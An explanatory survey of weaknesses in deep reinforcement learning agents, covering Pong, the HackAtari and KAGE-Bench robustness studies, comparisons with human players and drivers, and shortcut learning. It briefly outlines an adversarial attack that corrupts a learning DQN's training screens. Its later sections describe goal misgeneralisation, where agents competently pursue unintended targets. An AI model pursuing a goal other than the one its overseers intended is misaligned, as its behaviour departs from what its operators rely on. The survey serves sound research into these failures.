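# Explainability, confidence and bias in deep reinforcement learning agents, compared with human robustness

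## What is a deep reinforcement learning agent, and what are its weaknesses?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The program, called an agent, observes a situation, chooses an action, and receives whatever reward follows. Engineers have trained agents to play board and video games, control robots, fly high-altitude balloons and cut the energy data centres use for cooling. The best-known example is probably AlphaGo, which in 2015 became the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap.

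An agent that scores highly on its training task may still fail when the task changes slightly. Its owner may not know why it chose an action, how likely it is to succeed, or how training has skewed its choices. Researchers describe these as problems of robustness, explainability, confidence and bias, and a very simple game is enough to illustrate each one.

### Pong as a learning problem

Pong is an early table-tennis video game. In the version most researchers use, described in the Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation, the agent controls the right-hand paddle and plays against a computer-controlled opponent on the left. The agent wins a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own. A game ends when one side has 21 points.

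The state, s, is the situation the agent faces at a given moment. In Pong, the raw input is a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels. One picture cannot show which way the ball is moving, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the paper that made the field popular, gave its network a stack of the last four pictures, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The action, a, is one of six joystick settings, which in Pong move the paddle up, move it down or leave it still. The reward, r, is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 the rest of the time, which is nearly every step.

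The policy, π, is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action, π(a | s). Training aims at a policy with a high return, the total reward from now on with later rewards counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length survey, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to hurry. With γ = 0, the agent would pursue only the immediate reward, so in Pong it would value almost every move at zero.

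The discussion below relies mostly on two predictions of the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When the ball is heading for a corner that the opponent cannot reach, V should be close to 1. When the ball is about to pass above the agent's paddle, Q should be higher for moving up than for moving down. The agent has to estimate V and Q from experience, and these value estimates can be wrong.

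### How the agent learns

Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely used methods, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s′ is the state that follows, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and α, the learning rate, sets how far each correction goes. The part r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is a second opinion on the same quantity, formed one step later, when the agent has seen the reward and the next picture. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. Suppose the estimate for "up" is 0.50, no point falls at this step, the best estimate in the next state is 0.60, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. The later opinion is 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594, the gap is 0.094, and the estimate rises to 0.5094. A point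 won directly changes only the estimate for the last move before it. Over many repetitions the credit works its way back to the earlier move that actually won the rally.

A table with one entry for every possible screen would be too large to store. Mnih and colleagues therefore had a network compute Q from the pixels, and adjusted its weights to shrink the squared difference between the two estimates of Q. Their agent, the deep Q-network or DQN, took random actions at first and fewer as training went on. It learned from a random sample of stored past moves as well as fresh ones. After 10 million frames, it averaged 20 at Pong (points won minus points lost), compared with −3 for an expert human player after about two hours of practice and −20.4 for random play.

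Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy directly. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes a form that moves the network's weights θ in the direction ∇θ log π(a | s; θ) · (R − b), where R is the return that followed action a and b is a baseline, usually the agent's own value estimate V(s). With this baseline, an action becomes more probable when the return was higher than V(s) and less probable when it was lower.

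*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) recounts that Andrej Karpathy beat Pong with a policy-gradient network that had only one hidden layer of 200 units.

Neither method has a term for balls, paddles or the game's goal. Training strengthens whatever pixel patterns correlate with a higher return, and most of the weaknesses below result from this.

### What comes out of the network, and what does not

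The 2013 network outputs a value estimate, Q(s, a), for each action. The 2016 network outputs a probability for each action and a single number for V(s). During a rally, for example, it might assign 0.91 to "up", divide the rest among the other five actions, and output 0.7 for V(s).

The 0.91 means that the agent will choose "up" 91% of the time in that state, not that it is 91% sure up is right. The number also depends on a setting that has nothing to do with evidence. The 2016 method adds a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, so that the agent keeps exploring. With a larger bonus, the same experience produces more even probabilities.

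V is closer to a forecast, but it is an average, so very different positions can have the same V. V can be 0 when neither side is about to score, or when the next shot is equally likely to win or lose the point.

The network's outputs include no reason for the action and no signal that the situation is unlike anything in training. The last step of the policy network, called softmax, turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, so a network trained on Pong and then shown a screen from another game will still produce six probabilities, possibly with 0.99 on one of them. Giving the network a memory does not by itself solve this. Murphy notes that policies with memory usually do well when the agent sees only part of the situation, but they do not explicitly represent uncertainty and so typically do not plan actions to gather information.

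### Four weaknesses

Robustness means continuing to perform well when the task or its appearance changes but the goal stays the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) describes a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This makes the game no harder, but agents trained on ordinary Pong do worse at it because they have come to rely on the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. Part of the literature defines robustness more narrowly. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu et al., 2022) uses the word only for worst-case performance within a stated range of disturbances, and uses "generalization" for success in unseen settings, such as a self-driving car in a new city. The broader definition covers both and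 suits a comparison with people better, since hardly anyone measures people by their worst-case performance.

An agent lacks explainability when people cannot adequately explain why it acts as it does. Judging by its layer sizes, the 2013 network has roughly 680,000 adjustable numbers for Pong. Anyone with a copy can read all of them without learning its strategy. Watching it play may not help much either. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a seemingly skillful shot that the opponent could not return. After marking which pixels affected the agent's output, the researchers concluded that it had fitted itself to one predictable opponent. They thought no one could have reached this conclusion from its play alone. Two years later, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) listed that conclusion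 among claims that their proponents had not tested by experiment. So even for a game this simple, a winning record and a picture of the relevant pixels did not establish what the agent was doing.

Good confidence estimates are calibrated, so an agent should win about 80% of the rallies in which it puts its chance of winning at 80%. A standard Pong agent doesn't output such an estimate, and any substitute has to cover two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. In the current standard version of Pong, for example, the game ignores the agent's new choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action, and no amount of practice will make that predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of experience. An agent that has rarely met a steeply angled ball is uncertain in this sense, and practice with more steep balls would reduce that uncertainty.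 An operator would want to accept the risk in the first case and collect more data or call in a person in the second, but a single V(s) does not distinguish between them.

"Bias" causes the most confusion, because researchers use it for three different faults.

In one sense, bias means that a policy relies on accidental cues. Such a cue, usually called a shortcut, goes with the right action throughout training but isn't the reason the action is right. The standard example is the opponent's paddle in Pong.

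Bias also has a statistical meaning, which is an error that does not average out. A value estimate is biased in this sense if it differs systematically from the return the agent actually gets. It is usually too high, because the "max" in the Q-learning update tends to pick estimates that happen to be too high. An agent can have this bias without relying on any shortcut. Conversely, a Pong agent that depends entirely on the opponent's paddle may predict its own score very accurately as long as the opponent behaves as usual.

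An agent's training data can also be skewed. A photo classifier learns from pictures that somebody else collected, whereas an agent's own choices largely determine what it learns from. Mnih and colleagues (2013) explain that if the best-looking action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data, and if the preference switches to the right, samples from the right will dominate instead. They warn that this feedback loop can trap an agent in a poor policy. When the decisions concern people, the skew can amount to unfair treatment. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, point out that an agent that maximises reward without regard to fairness can create disparities between groups or individuals, and they test a remedy on simulated lending and college admissions. In lending, the loop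 could arise if an agent refused most applicants from one group, because it would then see few repayments from that group and gather little evidence that could correct its decisions.

### Ordinary failure and adversarial attack

Much of the research on fragile agents concerns a different problem, adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately chooses an input or an opponent to make the agent fail. In an early example, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a DQN while it was learning Pong. The attacker trains a copy of the DQN alongside it, uses the copy to work out which changes to the screen would mislead the DQN, and feeds it the altered screens, so the DQN learns a bad policy.

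The failures described above need no such effort. They turn up when a sensor is slightly off, when a motor is weaker than the simulated one, or when other drivers behave in a way that was absent from training. Xu and colleagues call these naturalistic uncertainties and set them apart from designed attacks, though they observe that the methods overlap: many researchers who care about natural disturbances train their agents against an artificial adversary as a stand-in. Formally they look for the policy that solves

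max over π of min over U of J(π, U)

where J is the expected return and U is whatever may vary, be it the observation, the action, the reward or the way the environment responds.

A successful attack proves that an input exists on which the agent fails, often one very close to a normal input, but it gives little idea of how often the agent will fail in ordinary use. The distinction between attacks and ordinary failures is not perfectly sharp. Blüml and colleagues changed the opponent's behaviour in Pong knowing that agents might depend on it. However, a player could meet a lazier opponent in ordinary play, and nobody had to compute the change from the weights of a particular network.

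### Agents trained from scratch, and language models

The Pong agent starts with random weights and trains only on Pong. Many of the best-known systems that now undergo reinforcement learning are language models that have already learned to predict huge amounts of text. In Murphy's formulation, the state is the prompt plus the text produced so far, each action adds one more token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward usually comes only at the end, for instance for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the original model, so the training adjusts an existing policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, learned to work through mathematics and coding problems in this way. According to Murphy, the general view is that the original model already contained patterns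 of step-by-step reasoning and that the rewards amplified them.

The origin of a fault is harder to establish in a language model than in a Pong agent. The Pong agent's faults come from the game, the reward or the training method, but a language model's may also come from the text it was trained on. Unlike the Pong agent, a language model can also write out a reason for its answer or state how confident it is. These statements come from the same trained policy as the answer, and researchers have to test whether they match the computation that produced the answer.

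## How do agents and people compare when a familiar task changes?

A person who has practised Pong should find a lazy opponent easier to beat, yet agents trained on ordinary Pong do worse against one. To test how general this contrast is, Blüml and colleagues made small changes to many Atari games, mostly changes that should help the player. They then compared the scores of agents and people who had learned the original versions.

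### Editing a game while it runs

Researchers cannot rewrite the rules of these old games directly because the code is proprietary, so they overwrite the console's working memory during play. In *HackAtari*, the first description of the toolkit, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) worked out which memory cells control what. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a ten-lane road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game does not use the new value and overwrites it a moment later. To make the opponent lazy, the program checks at every step whether the ball is heading for the agent and, if it is, writes the opponent's old position back into cell 21.

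The toolkit began with 50 variations on 16 games and had grown to more than 200 by 2025. Some change only the appearance, such as giving the Boxing player a red body. Others remove a danger. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone, and in Freeway, the cars stop. In Frostbite, the drifting ice floes line up and stay still. One change to Space Invaders moves the player's shields three pixels to the right, which many people would not notice.

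### Agents, players and the measure of change

Blüml and colleagues tested six agents that learn from pixels. Four belong to the DQN family (DQN, C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), and the other two, PPO and IMPALA, use policy gradients. Each had trained only on the original game, for 200 million frames. The agents did not learn during the test, and each played 30 episodes of every version. The test covered 32 variations on 17 games, according to the paper's list, although its text gives the number of variations as 30 at one point.

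The human study used 15 of these games, with one variation each. Players recruited online practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. Each person played only one game and received £7, plus a bonus of up to £3 for high scores. The researchers excluded people who had clearly stopped playing or had technical trouble, which left 128 of the 160 who finished in the final dataset. The number 134 also appears once in the paper, without explanation.

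Atari scores run from single digits to hundreds of thousands, so the researchers calculated a relative performance change:

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M is the player's score on the original game and M′ the score on the changed one. R and R′ are the scores of random play on each. In Pong, for example, people's score rose from −15.2 to −12.2. Random play scored −20.6 on both versions, so people's lead over it grew from 5.4 points to 8.4, a change of +55%. DQN's lead shrank from 39.6 points to 5.6, a change of −86%.

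### What happened to the scores

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. The table gives average scores before and after the change for nine of the 15, including the two on which people got worse.

| Game and change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
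| Boxing: player is red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars give chase | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

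DQN's failure on Freeway is probably the hardest to excuse. With no moving traffic, the chicken only has to walk forward, yet in a typical game DQN never got it across. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, had no trouble with this change, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

One of those ten losses is doubtful. In Bowling, IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, and this counts as a 57% loss only because the score from random play rose more, from 63 to 90. The other nine losses are clear in the raw scores.

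The formula can also make human results look better than they are. In Boxing, people scored below random play on both versions, but they were closer to it on the second, which counts as an improvement of 53%. With as few as eight players per game, the small gains in Pong, Boxing and Breakout could easily be noise. The large gains in Kangaroo, Frostbite, Seaquest and River Raid are much more convincing.

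Comparing raw scores avoids the formula. IMPALA outscored the participants on 12 of the 15 original games, but on only 5 of the 15 changed ones. The change usually reversed the ranking, but IMPALA still beat people comfortably at Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders after losing some of its score. On average, it also stayed ahead of a tougher standard, the scores of professional game testers. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the tester's score, IMPALA's average across the 32 variations remained above 1. That average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a few zeros do not lower it. The testers' scores also come from the original games, because no tester played the changed ones.

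### How fair was the comparison?

The agents had far more practice than people did. At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames amount to 926 hours of play, or about 39 days without a break. That is between 3,700 and 5,600 times as long as the 10 to 15 minutes that people had. Even if the scored session on the original game counts as practice, the agents had about 2,000 times as much.

The agents' much longer practice makes their failures look worse, since it should have taught them what the game is about. But it also means that the study compared specialists with beginners. A player who has spent 39 days on one version may have formed habits that a beginner has not had time to develop, and none of the participants had practiced nearly that much. Such habits may matter for people too. When the maze in Ms. Pac-Man changed, people lost 37% by the formula, compared with 67% to 98% for the agents.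 Blüml and colleagues suggest that fatigue is the likely cause, but that players may also have learned a safe route that did not carry over to the new maze.

Agents can reach a beginner's level on an unchanged game. In *PlayTrain* (2026), 20 people who knew only the controls played eight games for 100 seconds each, on the same levels as the agents. At least one of PPO and IMPALA reached the human average on six of the eight games. On one of those six, CoinRun, only IMPALA did, and it needed 81 million steps.

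Several features of the HackAtari study favoured people. People always played the changed version last, so some of their improvement may reflect practice. A second group that played the original game throughout would have shown how much. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the changed version, but the agents could not. In Freeway, people could read on the briefing page that all cars would be stopped. The researchers also picked variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to hold steady or improve, so the results do not show how often an arbitrary change would hurt an agent. Some of the other variations did no harm; for example, PPO's score rose from 391 to 413 when all the Breakout blocks were red.

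Earlier experiments by Delfosse and colleagues mostly rule out the possibility that the changed games are simply harder for a neural network. Their PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 at that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent, but a PPO agent trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1. The network could learn the new version, but what it had learned from ordinary Pong did not transfer.

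In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, by contrast, PPO scored 0 on the versions without dangers even after training on them, probably because removing the enemies also removed the easy early points that guide trial-and-error learning. The changes made these games simpler only for a player who already understood the goal. In Kangaroo, a person can see that the way to the joey is clear, but an agent that never reaches the reward by chance has nothing to learn from.

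None of this explains the agents' failures in Freeway or Boxing, where the old strategy could still have worked. An operator whose machine stops working when a colour changes would also not care much that the people had been briefed. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* measures the gap between trained agents and lightly practised adults on selected changes, which is a narrower comparison than its title suggests.

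### When only the appearance changes

Many HackAtari variations change how the game behaves, so a failure could come from the agent's visual perception or from its strategy. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using a simple platform game in which the agent runs to the right and jumps over obstacles. Researchers can change the background, lighting, colours and other visual details independently, without affecting the physics or the rewards.

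The benchmark has 34 pairs of a training version and a test version, grouped into six suites. Each pair differs in one visual setting. The researchers define the generalisation gap of a policy π as

Δ(π) = J(π; D_train) − J(π; D_eval)

where J is the expected return, D_train is the set of appearances used in training and D_eval the set used in the test. A gap of 0 means that the new appearance made no difference to the return.

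Because the game underneath is identical, they can prove that any such gap comes from how the policy responds to the pictures. Suppose that graphics setting ξ draws situation s as picture o with probability O_ξ(o | s). The agent's behaviour in that situation is then

π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s)

An agent's overall behavior at any point on a course is the average of its reactions to all the pictures it might see there. New graphics change only this average, so they affect the score exactly as if a different player had taken over on the same course.

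The researchers trained PPO ten times on each pair. These are the average success rates. An agent succeeds if it covers 490 units, nearly the whole course, before time runs out.

| What changed | Pairs | Success in training version | Success in test version | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters (brightness, hue, noise) | 9 | 83% | 11% | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 21% |
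| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| Appearance of the agent's own character | 5 | 76% | 60% | 2% |

These averages combine very different results. Rotating all the hues by 180 degrees cut success from 86% to 1%, and replacing a black background with visual noise cut it from 90% to 1%. Characters drawn from a set of 27 had no effect when they wandered through the scene, but seven shapes that looked just like the agent's own character cut success from 75% to 6%.

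Agents trained on more varied backgrounds coped much better with new colours. When the background became purple, lime or indigo, the performance of agents trained only on black fell from 90% to 1%. For agents trained on red, green and blue, it fell from 80% to 65%.

The return can hide these failures. The game rewards covering new ground and penalizes jumping, standing still and taking time, so an agent that regularly gets stuck just before the end still collects most of the reward. In one pair, changing the background picture lowered the return by 170 and success from 94% to 85%. In another, changing the platforms from cyan to red lowered the return by 161, but success fell from 86% to 32%. A gap between versions can also be small because the agent fails in both.

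Success rates can mislead too. A program that always runs right and jumps, without looking at the screen, succeeds 59% of the time, but its return is about −5,000, worse than random play. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore report distance, success and return together.

They also tried a standard remedy, pasting randomly coloured rectangles over the training pictures so that the agent learns not to depend on any one patch. This raised test success on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but often not by much. Success rose from 1% to 3% with rotated hues and fell from 32% to 4% on the red platforms.

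The ranking of visual changes may not hold for other agents or games. The researchers chose the 34 pairs after a trial run with PPO, and their agent sees one picture at a time with no memory of earlier ones. For each version, they also report the best result reached at any point in training. This flatters the agent, because an engineer who cannot test on the new appearance would not know which point to pick. The researchers did not test people on the game, though it seems safe to assume that a person who had learned the course would cope with red platforms.

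### What people already know

Changing a game's appearance can badly hurt people's performance if it removes the cues they rely on. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They redrew the game in several ways without changing the rules, and had a different group of 120 people play each version without telling them the goal.

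People took 1.8 minutes on average to finish the original game. They took 4.3 minutes when plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable objects, and 6.1 minutes when the pictures were misleading, such as ice cream in place of spikes. When decoy blocks covered the platforms, hiding where the objects were, they took 7.7 minutes. With all these cues removed at once, people needed about 20 minutes and died 40 times, compared with 3.3 times in the original. Many said that they could finish only by memorising the route.

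The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so the researchers trained one on smaller versions. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could be walked on did not significantly affect its performance. It slowed down only when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, and then it took almost twice as many steps. The researchers attributed this to the network's built-in tendency to treat similar-looking patches alike.

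Researchers disagree about how much prior knowledge of particular objects helps people learn a new game. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams in Frostbite, and new players scored about the same in their first game as players who could see them clearly (417 and 356, a difference well within chance). Reading the instruction manual first raised the score to 1,848. Tsividis and colleagues concluded that knowing what a bird is helps very little, and that people learn fast because they expect a world made of objects and quickly work out what each one does. Dubey and colleagues did find a benefit from recognising particular objects, but they found a larger one from being able to tell that there were objects at all, so the two studies agree that the more general expectation is important.

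People can still use nearly all of this knowledge in HackAtari, because objects look like objects, ladders lead upwards and the arrow keys work as expected. People would compare less favourably with agents if the changes targeted human habits. When Dubey and colleagues turned the screen on its side or reversed the arrow keys, people took about 3 minutes instead of 1.8.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people, and the result looks a lot like the shortcuts that agents learn. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

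These experiments, however, measured how quickly beginners learn, and the agent started afresh on each version. A human equivalent of the HackAtari test would train people on the ordinary game and then switch the pictures. Nobody did this, so the experiments do not show that people are as fragile as agents. They do suggest that some of the agents' weakness may come from narrow training rather than from reinforcement learning as a method. A participant who adapts to a new version of Frostbite in a few minutes draws on decades of experience with other things, while the agent has only ever seen Frostbite. This is one reason to test language models, which have much broader training, on unfamiliar games.

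### How reliable are human drivers?

Games tolerate mistakes that a road does not. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI researchers measure average performance, while jobs such as driving depend on the worst case, where people are extraordinarily good. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is

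100,000,000 × 100 = 10,000,000,000

decisions per death, or a reliability of 99.99999999%. For comparison, the post cites a text-generating model that researchers had specifically trained to avoid bad outputs, which reached about 99.997%. It failed roughly 3 times in 100,000, so the driver's failure rate is about 300,000 times lower. The same reasoning gives one fatal error per billion opportunities for airline pilots.

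The post's figure of 100 decisions per mile is an admitted guess, but the conclusion holds for almost any reasonable number. With only one decision per mile, the driver's failure rate would be one in 100 million, still about 3,000 times lower than the model's.

A more serious problem is that the two rates measure different things. A bad output is a single mistake, but a death on the road usually takes several mistakes in a row, or one that nobody corrects in time. Commenters pointed out that drivers make many errors and fix most of them a moment later. Engineers have also spent a century designing roads and cars so that ordinary human errors rarely kill. The 1-in-10-billion figure therefore reflects drivers, cars and roads together, and is a poor measure of how often a person misjudges a situation. One commenter suggested that the human skill is mainly caution, since a driver who sees something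 strange ahead slows down. The agents in the Atari and platform games had no comparable option, because their games offered no reward for stopping to work out what had changed.

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the post's description of self-driving cars as stuck in permanent testing is out of date. The taxis' crash records allow a more direct comparison with human drivers than guesses about decisions per mile, but deaths are so rare that comparing death rates takes an enormous number of miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average human driver would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of covering 300 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles with no deaths before it could conclude, with 95% confidence, that its cars are safer than people on this measure. Crashes that cause injuries are more common, so they allow a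 comparison sooner, provided the human figures come from similar roads and count the same kinds of crash, but they don't settle how cars and people compare in the very worst cases.

A good record would also not be evidence that a reinforcement learning agent like those tested above can match a human driver. As the post notes, self-driving systems combine several models inside a larger engineered framework, and their reliability depends on the whole system.

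## Why do agents choose the right action for the wrong reason?

Agents trained on ordinary Pong do badly against a lazy opponent because the ordinary opponent's paddle is nearly always level with the ball. The game moves that paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. An agent can therefore return the ball by keeping its own paddle level with the opponent's, without using the ball's position.

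### The opponent's paddle as a cue

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent whose decisions people can read as a series of comparisons. In the Pong position the paper examines, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Nobody had reported this shortcut before, even though Pong is one of the field's oldest test games.

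To test how well one cue could replace the other, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were recorded every ten frames while a random player ran for 100,000 frames. The two heights had a correlation of 99.6%. The game also draws the ball with a flicker, which probably makes the paddle the steadier cue. The heights should differ most when a shot is too steep for the opponent to reach. By then the agent is about to win the point and its own position hardly matters, so training seldom penalises it for relying on the paddle.

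Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. Ordinary deep agents, which learn from pixels, dropped to about the level of random play, although importance maps had marked the ball as relevant to their decisions. They might have failed only because they had never been trained on a screen without that paddle. The lazy opponent is better evidence, since all the usual objects stay on the screen and only the relation between paddle and ball changes. Some agents depend on the cue more than others. In tests by Blüml and colleagues, the lazy opponent hurt DQN far more than IMPALA.

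### A toy version of the problem

Suppose an agent aims its paddle at the height

aim = w₁ × (ball height) + w₂ × (opponent's paddle height), with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

In training, the ball and the opponent's paddle are at the same height. If both are at 100, the agent aims at 100 whatever the weights are, so every such policy returns every ball and earns the same reward. If the opponent's paddle is instead frozen at 120 while the ball arrives at 100, an agent with w₂ = 0.8 aims at 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 120 = 116, which is 16 pixels off. With w₂ = 0.2, it is only 4 pixels off. A Pong paddle is 16 pixels tall, so the agent can be about 8 pixels off-centre and still hit the ball, but any w₂ above 0.4 loses the point.

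More practice at ordinary Pong would not reveal the difference, because explanations that agree on all the training data lead to the same reward. The final weights depend on something else, such as their starting values. If they start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.6, the agent aims too low at first. Both cues have the same value, so each correction raises both weights equally, and learning stops at 0.2 and 0.8. Swapping the starting values gives 0.8 and 0.2 instead. The two agents have identical training scores, but only one can beat a lazy opponent.

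Flicker makes matters worse. Suppose the agent's reading of the ball's height has random errors with variance σ_b², and the paddle is an imperfect guide with independent errors of variance σ_p². The average squared error in the aim is then w₁²σ_b² + w₂²σ_p², which is smallest when

w₂ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_p²).

If the ball's variance is four times the paddle's, the best value of w₂ is 0.8. In that case training actively rewards the shortcut.

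An agent can also create a misleading coincidence through its own behaviour. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *“Superstition” in the Network*, trained five agents on a game called Invest, in which a banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 time steps. All five learned to pay the banker, run to a far corner and wait there for the money. Waiting beside the banker would have let them reinvest sooner. Because the run took about as long as the delay, the researchers concluded that the agents treated reaching the corner as part of what produced the reward. They inferred this from watching the agents play and did not test it by changing the delay.

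### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

The best-known early example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Unlike in the more ordinary failure, where an agent loses its competence in a new setting, the agent stays competent but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward.

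A later test in *CoinRun* by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the coin mattered little to a standard agent. The agent reached the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random reached it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the way. The researchers thought the agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

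The agent's value estimate, V, followed yet another cue. Langosco and colleagues found that V was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall passable, V was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had apparently learned to keep moving right, while the value estimate had learned to favour touching the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from V would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

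It is hard to predict which cue an agent will follow. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape.

### How earlier training shapes later goals

Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Twelve agents each learned to find one of 12 objects. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, producing 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with an irrelevant object in the maze for at least part of their training.

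The researchers put each of the 298 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been training goals, and ran 100 episodes per pair for each agent, more than eight million in all.

Training gave the agents little reason to rank most of these objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

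P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the gem. The results are compatible because the strength of a cue depended on the particular colour and shape. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects of other shapes to diamonds of other colours. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

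Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the old preference interfered with learning a new one. An agent that learned to seek a red object before training on a red cross came to favour red even more, but it learned much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

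Brown and Young explain this with a model that also fits the toy Pong agent. A list of weights w represents what the agent has learned to value, φ lists the features of the current goal, and a matrix S sets how strongly each feature affects learning. Training changes the weights until the goal's value, φ · Sw, reaches a fixed target 1/τ:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

If two equally strong cues start with weights of 0 and 0.6 and the target is 1, the gap is 0.4. Each weight gains 0.2, so the weights end at 0.2 and 0.8, as in Pong. Likewise, if an agent already values red highly, its value for a red cross starts close to the target, so the weight on the cross shape increases only a little.

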